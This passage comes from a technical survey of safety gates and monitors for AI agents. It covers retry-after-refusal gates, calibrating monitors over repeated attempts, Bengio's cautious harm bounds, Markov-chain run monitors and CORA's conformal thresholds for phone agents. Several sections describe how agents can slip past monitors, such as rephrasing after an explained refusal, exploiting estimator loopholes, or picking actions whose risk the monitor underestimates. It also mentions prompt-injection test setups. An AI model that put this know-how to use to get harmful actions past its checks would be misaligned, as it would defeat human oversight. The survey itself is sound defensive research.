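| Ignore the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
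| Drop refused actions and keep the rest of the episode | 31.1% | 19.0% |

The predictions from reruns were 0.8 and 0.7 percentage points below the live rates, within the 1.5-point margin the researchers had set in advance. The simpler readings were off by 2.3 to 17.9 points. Treating a refusal as the end of the run underestimated the rates by 4.3 points for the looser gate and 6.5 for the stricter one, because it left out all harm after a refusal.

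The harm after refusals was substantial. The published rates imply that, among the episodes in which the stricter gate refused something, about 71% were harmful without a gate and 26% with it. If every refusal had ended the episode, about 11% would have been harmful. Of the episodes with no harm before the refusal and at least one step left, about one in six became harmful afterwards.

The method may slightly underestimate harm. Predictions were also within their margins in two earlier tests, one with a smaller coding agent and one with an airline booking assistant, but live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than predicted in all four comparisons. An operator whose estimate is close to the limit should allow for this.

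These are harm rates per episode, so they don't show how often an action with a given score does harm after a refusal. The reruns also contain scored actions with known outcomes, so an operator could use them to fit a separate calibration curve for actions that follow a refusal.

### The decision to approve a gate

The researchers had decided in advance to approve a gate if one-sided 95% confidence bounds put harm at no more than 25% and task success at no less than 37%. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate, because each one's harm rate could have been above or below 25%. When the reruns were included, the stricter gate passed, with harm of at most 16.6% and success of at least 38.9%, and the looser gate failed. Live runs led to the same decisions.

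Treating refusals as stops would have reversed both decisions if the operator had used the estimates without confidence bounds. The looser gate would have passed, since its estimated harm rate of 24.5% is just below the limit. The stricter gate would have failed because every stopped episode counts as a failed task, which left its estimated success rate at only 33.4%. With confidence bounds, the same method would have led the operator to approve neither gate. Dropping the refused actions gave the right decision for both, but its errors of more than two points could easily change the result for a gate nearer the limit.

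The reruns took 31,706 calls to the agent, 15% of the 204,875 that the live tests of both gates used. That percentage overstates the savings, because the live tests were larger than necessary. In simulations, 2,232 live episodes per gate were enough to reach both decisions about 92% of the time. A test of that size would take roughly 64,000 calls, twice as many as the reruns.

Creating the log took another 102,779 calls. An operator who already has a log with saved sandboxes can halve the number of calls needed for the decision, but one who has to create the log would need more than twice as many calls as the smaller live test. Reruns also avoid exposing users to an untested gate.

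If the operator changes the retry limit or the refusal message, they can reuse the saved sandboxes and need to repeat only the reruns. A new agent is harder to assess. When the researchers replaced a 14-billion-parameter agent with the 27-billion-parameter one, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, even with the same inputs and random seeds, so they could not use the old log to determine the new agent's harm rate.

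### Why a threshold for one attempt does not carry over

A different approach is to set the threshold for all attempts at a task as a group. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied monitors that raise an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. If each safe attempt has an independent 5% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. To keep that chance at 5% per task, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.5%.

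Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, though. The rate per task can be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks always set off the alarm, to 50%, if no task sets it off more than once. An operator therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per attempt, however many attempts they measure. Gao instead takes the highest score among the safe attempts at each task, then sets the threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it.

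The main test used AgentDojo's simulated office and banking work. A small Qwen agent read a tool result that contained an attacker's instructions, and the monitors predicted whether the agent would carry them out. Gao varied the number of attempts per task and recalibrated the threshold each time. The results for a monitor that reads the visible text were:

| Attempts per task | False alarms, 5% target | Detection, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Detection, 10% target |
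|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 36% | 9% | 64% |
| 3 | 4% | 19% | 13% | 74% |
| 5 | 2% | 9% | 12% | 67% |
| 10 | 3% | 5% | 20% | 58% |

"False alarms" is the share of tasks with any safe attempts in which at least one safe attempt set off the alarm. "Detection" is the equivalent share for harmful attempts. With the 5% target, detection fell from 36% to 5% as the number of attempts rose. More safe attempts mean a higher maximum score, so the threshold has to rise, and the extra chances to catch a harmful attempt did not make up for the higher threshold.

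The table's percentages come from few tasks. The 36% is 5 of 14 tasks, and the 5% is 2 of 38. When Gao used a single attempt per task and changed which attempt was used, detection with the 10% target ranged from 5% to 94%. The table supports recalibrating for each number of attempts, but it doesn't show precisely how much detection an operator would lose.

Calibrating on groups didn't guarantee that the false alarm rate would meet the target either. With ten attempts and a 10% target, the text monitor's false alarm rate was 20%. A monitor that read the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, had a rate of 18.7%. Gao calculates that a rate at least that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test tasks came from the same distribution. The test tasks differed from the calibration tasks, so the high rates look like a result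 of dataset shift.

Another activation monitor discriminated well, ranking a harmful attempt above a safe one 92% of the time, but with the 5% target it detected none of the 38 tasks with harmful attempts.

Grouping also reduces the amount of calibration data, because ten attempts at one task count as one example. Gao shows that certifying any threshold for a 5% target with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent tasks with safe attempts. A second test, on tasks in a web application, had only 23, so Gao set no threshold.

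If an agent can try again after a refusal, a dangerous task gets through as soon as one harmful attempt scores at or below the threshold. An operator who wants to stop 95% of dangerous tasks would therefore calibrate on the lowest score, rather than the highest, among the harmful attempts at each task. Those attempts should come from an agent that has been refused. Gao's ten attempts were separate runs of the same task, and Gao notes that they don't represent a system that stops at the first alarm.

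### Limiting the number of retries

Most gates that allow retries also limit them. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests a guard for agents that operate a desktop computer. When the guard blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. If the original proposal and two retries all fail, the episode ends and counts as unsuccessful. The limit applies separately at each point in the task, so an agent that gets past one point can make up to three proposals at the next.

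They used 45 tasks with harmless instructions and a hidden hazard. One instruction, for example, was to clear the YouTube history on a computer that also held browsing history from other sites, which the agent should have left alone. The agent could complete every task safely:

| | Safe completion | Unsafe completion | Ended after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 28 | 17 | – |
| Guard with two retries | 28 | 15 | 2 |

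The guard made one unsafe run safe and ended another unsafe run. It also ended a run that had been safe without it. With only three changed outcomes, the benefit could be due to chance.

The retry limit was probably not the main weakness, because limiting retries makes no difference if the guard accepts the first harmful proposal. On a separate set of labelled actions, the guard was right 80% of the time overall, but only 50% on actions from tasks like these.

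A retry limit can also trigger human review. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that permanently block a call once the agent has used up its retries, then alert a reviewer and send them the full history, including all the earlier feedback. The reviewer can treat repeated refusals as evidence of danger.

### Refusals that give a reason

Retries might make an agent safer if a refusal explains what was wrong. *Environment Steering* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to disclose the wrong patient's Social Security number. The system refuses, tells the agent it may disclose only the requested patient's number, and checks the agent's revised call before running it. The five-try calculation leaves out this possibility because it assumes every retry is equally dangerous.

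*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, comparing refusals with and without reasons. Its system checks actions against formal rules, so repeating a forbidden call in the same circumstances never works. This separates the effect of the reasons from the chance that a noisy monitor will approve a repeated call. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 customer-service tasks under both conditions. The reasons included the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

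| | Refusal only | Refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes flagged for breaking the written policy | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Agents that were given reasons for a refusal repeated themselves less and fixed more of their mistakes, though still fewer than one in ten. A language model did the flagging, checking for violations that the formal rules might have missed. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that reasons made the accepted actions safer. Reasons could still help at a gate based on scores by reducing repeated attempts.

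Some of the safety benefit of a refusal may not depend on what it tells the agent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a gate that predicts an action's consequences and returns the prediction to the agent when it blocks the action. With one Qwen agent, the gate raised a safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When they replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, safety was even higher, at 88.6, but the task completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. In this case, the relevant predictions seem to have helped the agent finish its work more than they helped it stay safe. When they inverted the predictions, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7, presumably because the agent did too little to break many rules.

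How an agent responds to a refusal that gives reasons also depends on the model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studied a search tool that refuses when it can't support an answer and explains why. Three agents declined to answer 24.4% of unanswerable questions without these refusals and 83.7% with them. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The refusals concerned missing information rather than harm, but the harm rate under a retry gate could similarly depend on the model.

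Explaining a refusal can also help an agent get around the gate. *KAIJU* (2026) argues that an agent that learns why a call failed can rephrase the command, try another tool or probe for the limits of the policy, so its design returns only a generic error. The danger is probably greater for a score-based gate than for one with complete and exact rules, because an agent that knows which words raised its score may only need to change them. If a rule requires the customer's confirmation, the agent still has to get it even after learning why it was refused.

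An operator could use the saved sandboxes from *agent-risk* to measure which effect is larger. The operator would restore each refused episode twice, give the agent a reason for the refusal in one run and a generic error in the other, and compare how many runs of each kind end in harm.

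## Upper bounds on harm probability in the exploding bandit experiment

Gates usually compare a best estimate of the probability of harm with a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a cautious upper bound instead, so that an action runs only if its risk is low enough under every plausible account of the world.

### Averaging theories or taking the worst one

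The monitor uses several theories, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. A theory starts with a prior weight, which rises or falls depending on how well the theory predicts each new observation. The result is its posterior weight, and the weights of all theories add up to 1.

Suppose an agent wants to delete old files from a shared folder, and the monitor has three theories:

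| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the folder | 80% | 0.1% |
| Colleagues use it, and backups work | 17% | 0.5% |
| Colleagues use it, and backups have failed | 3% | 20% |

The average harm probability, weighted by plausibility, is 0.08% + 0.085% + 0.6%, or about 0.77%. A gate with a 1% threshold would allow the deletion. The highest harm probability among the three theories is 20%, so a gate that used it would block the deletion.

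If the weights are right, the average is calibrated, and about 0.77% of deletions in situations like this one will cause harm. But an agent may work with the same folder for months, and only one theory is true of that folder. If the backups have failed, every such deletion there has a 20% risk of harm.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging their estimates of harm is like taking a vote, and the correct member can be outvoted. The most pessimistic member's estimate is at least as high as the correct member's, whoever is right.

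### The set of plausible theories

For almost any action, some theory predicts disaster, so the monitor has to ignore very implausible theories. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the gate more cautious. With α = 1, only the top theory remains.

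In the example, the failed-backup theory has 3% of the total weight. It stays in the set when α = 2%, which gives a bound of 20%. If α is raised to 10%, the theory drops out and the bound falls to 0.5%, below the average of 0.77%. Too large an α can therefore put the "upper bound" below the best estimate.

Bengio and colleagues prove when the bound holds (their Proposition 4.5). Choose an acceptable probability of failure, δ. If

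α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability never exceeds the highest one in the plausible set, at any step or for any action. If the three theories started with equal weights and δ is 5%, α must be below 5% × 1/3, or about 1.7%. With α = 10%, the same calculation gives only about a 70% chance that the bound always holds.

The proof works because data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the weight never falls that low, the true theory stays in the plausible set, so the maximum risk over the set is at least the true risk.

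The bound does not require independent observations, which matters because an agent's next action usually depends on what it has already seen. It also covers all actions at once, so the optimizer's curse does not invalidate it when an agent picks the action with the lowest bound.

For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues derive a different bound. It is the harm probability of the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. In the example, the bound is again 20%. It holds once there are enough observations, but the theorem does not specify how many are needed.

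Both results assume that the true theory has some prior weight. Suppose a coin is fair but the monitor has only two theories, that heads comes up 60% of the time or 40%. The monitor will forever swing between being almost certain of one wrong theory and almost certain of the other. A monitor for a real agent can fail in the same way if none of its theories includes the mechanism that causes harm. Adding more theories makes such an omission less likely, but it also leaves less prior weight for each, which requires a smaller α and so a more cautious gate.

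### Ten arms that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, like those of slot machines, and sees the reward. The bandit has ten arms, each with a random selection from ten possible features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

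The agent knows the arms' features but not the hidden list. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally plausible and updates their weights after each reward. It chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards.

If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit roughly equals the average reward of a typical best arm. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the limit causes an explosion 50% of the time, compared with 16% for an arm one point below it and about 2% for an arm two points below. The best arms are therefore the most dangerous, which is meant to represent a conflict between profit and safety.

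At each of up to 25 steps, a guardrail rules out every arm whose estimated chance of exploding exceeds a threshold C. If no arm is left, the episode ends safely. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails:

| Harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability | Almost no deaths at small C, but many at C = 10% |
| Average over all lists | No deaths at small C and many at larger C, generally with less reward than the true probability gave |
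| Highest among plausible lists | From many deaths to very few, depending on α |
| Bound for independent data | Few deaths and little reward |

With α near 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely rejected an arm, and the agent often died. Taking more risk raised the reward until C = 10%, where the reward lost to early deaths began to exceed the reward gained from risky arms. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, even at larger values of C, so both deaths and rewards were low. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths and sometimes the reverse.

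The theorem gives little support to those intermediate settings. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a bound that holds with 95% probability requires an α below about 0.005%, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.1%.

The average over all lists is perfectly calibrated in this experiment because the hidden list is drawn from the agent's prior and the calculations are exact. When the agent uses this average, its deaths at larger values of C occur because a 10% threshold allows a substantial risk at each of many steps, not because the probabilities are wrong.

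### A bound that fails on the dangerous arms

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. Bengio and colleagues measured how often the bound from the plausible set was higher than the true harm probability. This happened much more often than the theorem required, even with large values of α. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the bound with a large α was usually too low, so its high overall success rate came from less dangerous arms.

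This is probably because a large α leaves only a few theories, sometimes just one. Most hidden lists make any one arm look ordinary, so with little evidence, the leading theory tends to overestimate the rewards of the poorest arms and underestimate those of the best. In this bandit, a theory that underestimates an arm's reward also underestimates its danger.

A high overall success rate can conceal a bound's failures on dangerous arms, which are the ones a gate needs to block. Suppose 5% of the arms an agent tries are dangerous, and the bound is at least as high as the true harm probability for 97% of the safer arms but only 20% of the dangerous ones. The bound then holds for 93% of the arms tried. If a reward-seeking agent instead chooses dangerous arms 40% of the time, the bound holds for only 66% of its choices.

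In the exploding bandit experiment, the agent and the guardrail share the same beliefs, so when the guardrail underestimates the danger of an arm, the agent also underestimates its reward. This makes the guardrail's task easier than in a deployment where the agent predicts rewards more accurately than its monitor. If high reward itself causes the harm, such an agent will tend to choose the actions whose risk the monitor underestimates.

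### How risk accumulates over a run

If every step has a probability p of causing harm, given that none has occurred so far, the chance of harm within n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Risk per step | Over 25 steps | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 10% | 93% | Almost 100% |

Bengio and colleagues use the 93% figure to explain why even the guardrail that knew the true probabilities had many deaths at C = 10%. The figure is an upper limit for that guardrail, since many of the arms it allowed had less than a 10% chance of harm. To keep the chance of harm in a 25-step run to at most 1%, an operator would need a threshold of about 0.04% per step.

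Applying the formula to a probability averaged across theories can overstate the risk, because the same theory is true at every step. Suppose the agent in the shared-folder example makes 25 similar deletions. Using the average of 0.77% for each deletion gives a 17.5% chance of harm. Calculated separately for each theory, the chance is 2.5% if nobody uses the folder, 12% if the backups work and 99.6% if they have failed. The average of these three figures, weighted by the plausibility of each theory, is 7%. The monitor's estimate should fall after each harmless deletion, since a run without harm is evidence that the backups work.

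*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows how the harm rate per step can be low even when the rate per run is high. In its example, an agent opens a confidential certificate, pastes part of it into a note and, some steps later, emails the note to an outside address. If the run has 20 steps and only the email counts as harmful, the harm rate per step is 5%, even though the run leaked private data.

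They tested a gate calibrated on this rate per step, using recorded AgentDojo runs by two 14-billion-parameter agents. The gate stayed within its per-step limit, but at three of the four settings shown, the share of runs with harm was the same as without any gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%). Gates calibrated on harm over the whole run kept average harm below the limit, but at strict limits they did this by stopping almost every run.

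### Predicting where a run will end

A monitor can also score the chance that a whole run will reach an unsafe state. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, do this with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. For a household robot, a state might record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard works in four steps:

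1. Record runs of the agent and convert each moment into one of these states.
2. Count how often each state follows each other state. In one example, "stove on" followed "stove off, robot in the kitchen" in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.
3. From these frequencies, calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from each starting point.
4. During a new run, intervene when that chance exceeds a threshold.

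In simulated household tasks, the monitor either stopped the run or warned the agent and let it continue:

| Predicted risk that triggers the monitor | Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Above 70% | Stop | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Above 50% | Stop | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Above 30% | Stop | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Above 10% | Stop | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Above 10% | Warn | 14.1% | 47.7% |

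Warning the agent at 10% was safer and more productive than stopping it at 50%. But ProbGuard learns its probabilities from uninterrupted runs, so they may not hold after a warning. The logs without refusals in the previous section have the same problem.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on simulated driving, where it gave some warning before every violation. With a trigger of 70% risk, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 50%, the false alarm rate was 75%. At 30%, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run.

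An operator who waits for a predicted risk of 70% treats a false alarm as more than twice as bad as a violation. If that threshold is the only practical one, the scores may be too high. Wang and colleagues measured false alarm rates only on runs that ended safely, so those rates can't show whether the scores are too high. A calibration test would also need the runs that reached a predicted risk of 50% and then ended in a violation.

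The probabilities come from only 30 recorded runs per scenario. Wang and colleagues calculate that being 95% confident of an error of at most 10 percentage points would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. An error of 10 percentage points would still be far too large for a gate with a 1% threshold.

### The same risk level in different tasks

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a similar model for office and programming agents. The model tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, a run counts as violated if the agent has read sensitive data and then used the network in a way that can't be undone.

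Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs by Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. Across all tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% at the critical level. The mild level had the higher chance because the levels occur in different kinds of task. In communication tasks, the chance from the mild level was 85%, while in system administration and debugging it was below 5% from any level. A single figure for the mild level would therefore be badly miscalibrated for both groups of tasks, a case of the grouping loss described earlier. Dhodapkar and Pishori fit a separate model for each kind of task.

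On 72 test runs, their monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each action alone caught 52.6% and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Including the three most recent actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

Most of the monitor's success could come from knowing the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
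|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged all communication and data-handling tasks at the start, and no other tasks, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). This rule does nearly as well as the monitor without using any information about the agent's actions. The results therefore show that the base rate of harm depends strongly on the task, but they are weak evidence that the monitor can distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones within the same kind of task.

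The labels may also overstate harm. They depend mostly on which tools the agent used, so an email sent after reading sensitive data can count as a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive parts. A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one, although a version of the monitor that also used the previous level got the same results on the test runs.

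### Open problems and later work

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a problem with 1,024 theories, using exact calculations. A monitor for a coding agent would have to approximate the posterior weights, probably with a neural network, and search for the most cautious plausible theory before each action. It would also have to turn a written description of harm into something it can assign probabilities to. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power should make such estimates more accurate, so safety could improve as AI systems grow stronger.

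Approximation error can make the bound too low. An agent might also learn to exploit loopholes in the estimator, and would then mostly choose actions where the error is greatest. The theorem holds when the agent chooses actions by their bounds, but only if the monitor calculates those bounds correctly.

Overcaution is another open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimisation risky. The paper proves that if a given event is simple to describe, the agent's own policy will not cause it before a mentor does. It leaves a runnable version of the agent for future work.

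The 2024 proposal is also part of a wider programme to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such a system should keep several competing theories, because ignoring plausible alternatives makes its predictions both wrong and overconfident.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) continues this programme with a different guardrail rule. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. This measures the harm the answer adds rather than the total risk. However, an answer that raises the risk from 0.01% to 0.02% and one that raises it from 1% to 2% both add about 0.7 to the log-odds, although the second adds 100 times as much expected harm.

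The 2026 paper treats accumulation as a separate problem, because many individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. If 25 answers each add 0.1 to the log-odds and the increases add up, a 1% risk becomes 11%. The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the answers but leaves the method for future work. Its proposed guardrail would also estimate its own error and become more cautious when that error could change a decision, but nobody has built that estimator yet.

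## CORA, a phone agent with a threshold set to cap harm

*CORA*, published in April 2026, applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. The operator chooses a limit on harm, and a formula gives the threshold. The method requires only some kind of score and a set of labelled actions, whereas the bounds in the exploding bandit experiment require a monitor that can weigh every plausible theory.

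When the agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some typing, a model called the Guardian gives the action a harm score based on the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. If the gate blocks the action, a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the risk and chooses whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or have the agent reconsider. In one example, the system asks the user before the agent makes the final tap for a purchase in an app store.

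### From a harm budget to a threshold

The operator labels n actions that played no part in training the Guardian. The loss for an action is 1 if it is harmful and the gate would run it, and 0 otherwise. For a harm budget α, CORA uses the largest threshold τ that satisfies

(1 + number of harmful actions with scores at or below τ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next action as if it were harmful and the gate ran it.

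Suppose there are 99 labelled actions, 20 of them harmful, and the five lowest scores among the harmful ones are 0.12, 0.35, 0.48, 0.61 and 0.74. With a 5% budget, the gate may let through at most four of the harmful actions, since (1 + 4)/100 = 5%, so the threshold goes just below 0.74. With a 1% budget, it may let through none, so the threshold goes just below 0.12.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that this works. If someone knew the next action's label, they could set the threshold on all 100 actions, letting at most five harmful ones through. If the next action is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance that it is one of the harmful ones let through is at most 5%. The real threshold is set by assuming the worst about the next action, so it is never higher than this hypothetical one, and its risk is no greater.

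The last step holds only if raising the threshold can never lower the loss. CORA's proof leaves this step out. It treats the expected loss on the new action as equal to the average over all 100, although the threshold was fitted to only 99 of them. The conclusion is still correct for CORA's loss, which never falls as the threshold rises. For losses that can fall, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

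### Exchangeability instead of calibration

The formula uses the scores only to rank actions. If the Guardian squared all its scores, the limit in the example would move from 0.74 to about 0.55 and the same actions would run. Even with scores unrelated to harm, the gate would meet the budget, though it would have to block most actions.

CORA's scores are probably far from calibrated. About half of the Guardian's training examples were harmful, and training penalised errors on those examples three times as heavily as errors on the rest. Both choices push scores up. In a test with 1,075 actions and a 5% budget, the formula set the threshold at 0.952. If the scores were true probabilities, that threshold would permit actions with a 95% chance of harm. The published rates imply that the gate let 967 actions run, of which only 26 were harmful.

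The method assumes exchangeability rather than calibration. Exchangeability means that reordering the labelled actions and the next action does not change the probability of the sequence. This holds if the actions are independent draws from the same population. Dataset shift can break this assumption, just as it can make a calibrated score drift.

The formula also returns the least cautious threshold that fits the budget. In the same test, moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.952 let ten more actions run, six of them harmful. With the earlier losses of 1 for a needless block and 99 for a harmful action, running those ten produced a total loss of 594, compared with 4 for blocking them. An operator can choose any lower threshold without losing the guarantee.

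### What the budget covers

The average loss is taken over all proposed actions, so the budget caps the joint harm rate. CORA's developers describe a 1% budget as ensuring that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which would be a cap on the accepted harm rate. To convert one into the other, divide the budget by the share of actions that run:

| Share of proposed actions that run | Highest accepted harm rate under a 1% budget |
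|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% |

The guarantee about the actions that run therefore gets weaker as the gate blocks more. It also doesn't require the gate to block anything when harm is rarer than the budget allows. If 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a gate that runs everything meets a 1% budget, and with enough labelled actions the formula will usually set a threshold that lets every action run.

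The accepted harm rate is harder to cap because raising the threshold can lower it by letting in harmless actions or raise it by letting in harmful ones. To handle this, Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, estimates how much the risk changes when one labelled example is left out and subtracts that amount from the budget. In a test with 1,000 labelled images and a limit of 10% errors among the images that a classifier labelled rather than skipped, the correction was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. The correction depends on the data, but 0.6 points would use up more than half of a 1% harm budget.

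Even a valid cap limits only the average harm across accepted actions. *CASEL* (2026), which describes a gate for tool-using agents, warns that harm can be concentrated in a subset of those actions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice. Most fields in its tool calls are low-risk, so the average risk can stay within the overall limit while the risk in the recipient or account field exceeds that field's own limit. The paper proposes calibrating each kind of field separately.

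### Results on Phone-Harm

CORA also introduces Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 benign tasks. The harmful tasks cover 29 apps and are split equally among three kinds: requests that are themselves harmful, on-screen text that tries to redirect the agent, and harmless requests that the agent could carry out in a harmful way. A language model labels each step from the goal, the screen and the proposed action, without seeing what happens later. For two of the three kinds, it is instructed to answer "not harmful" when in doubt, so the harm rates may be too low.

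These are the results on the harmful tasks:

| | Joint harm rate | Accepted harm rate | Steps run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM phone agent, no gate | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.4% |
| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 4.30% | 7.97% | 46.5% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 22.59% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, no gate | 0.40% | 0.34% | 37.5% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.8% |

CORA had a higher joint harm rate, which is the rate its budget limits, than AutoGLM without a gate. Its accepted harm rate was somewhat lower, and it ran far more steps. Small differences deserve little weight because some of the figures contradict their definitions. The joint rate can't exceed the accepted rate, yet it does for GPT-5 mini and for the keyword rules.

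The last column, which the paper calls the "goal achievement rate", counts steps that ran, not tasks completed. A separate test measured task success on 20 ordinary phone tasks. AutoGLM completed 6 alone and 8 with CORA, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On Phone-Harm, CORA sent 19.2% of steps in harmful tasks to the Diagnostician and only 0.4% of steps in benign ones. CORA may interrupt more often elsewhere, since on MobileRisk, another benchmark for phone agents, it caught 76% of unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones.

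CORA's joint harm rate fell from 4.37% to 2.19% when the developers combined the two halves of Phone-Harm with equal weight. The rate fell because half of the steps now came from harmless tasks, not because the gate was better at stopping harm. Both figures would be within a 5% budget, but the guarantee applies to neither because the developers deliberately kept Phone-Harm separate from the source of the calibration data.

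### A second stage outside the guarantee

The Diagnostician can undo some of the gate's reduction in harm. At the same threshold of 0.952, the developers report a joint harm rate of 2.42% for the gate and 5.67% in a test of the Diagnostician. The second rate exceeds the 5% budget. The published rates imply that 967 actions ran in the gate's test, 26 of them harmful, and 1,003 ran in the Diagnostician's, 61 of them harmful. If both tests used the same 1,075 actions, the Diagnostician released 36 that the gate had stopped, and 35 of those were harmful.

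The formula counts only harmful actions that pass the threshold. To cover the whole system, an operator would have to count a harmful action as a loss whichever stage released it. If the second stage alone released more harm than the budget allows, lowering the first stage's threshold could not bring the total within budget.

### New apps, correlated steps and reactions to blocks

CORA can adjust for a new mix of apps by weighting each labelled action. The weight is the app's share of current use divided by its share of the calibration data. Measuring the current shares requires no labels.

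Suppose payment apps account for 50 of 1,000 calibration actions but 20% of current use. Payment actions get a weight of 20/5 = 4, and the others get 80/95, or about 0.84. At some threshold the gate would let through 8 harmful payment actions and 10 other harmful ones. Without weights, the corrected loss is 19/1,001, or 1.9%, which fits a 2% budget. With weights it is

(8 × 4 + 10 × 0.84 + 4) / (1,000 + 4) ≈ 4.4%,

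so the threshold has to come down. The 4 added at the top and bottom is the largest weight, which replaces the 1 in the original formula.

The weighting assumes that actions within each app are as risky as before and get similar scores to before, which may stop being true when a bank redesigns its payment screen. An app missing from the calibration data has no actions to weight, so weighting can't correct for it. CORA's developers also limit extreme weights for stability, and they don't claim that weighting restores the exact guarantee.

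Steps in the same run are correlated because they share a goal and often a mistake. The developers keep each run entirely within the training, calibration or test data, which stops near-copies from leaking between them, but steps from the same run are still correlated within the calibration data. In the extreme case where every step in a run has the same score and label, 1,000 steps from 50 runs provide no more evidence than 50 actions. The correction for the next action should then be 1/51, or about 2%, instead of 0.1%. *CASEL* avoids the problem by using one record per run.

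An agent that reacts to blocks causes a different problem, because labelled actions from runs without a gate include none of its retries. An operator could label actions from runs with the gate on and recompute the threshold, but the new threshold would block different actions and so change the agent's behaviour again.

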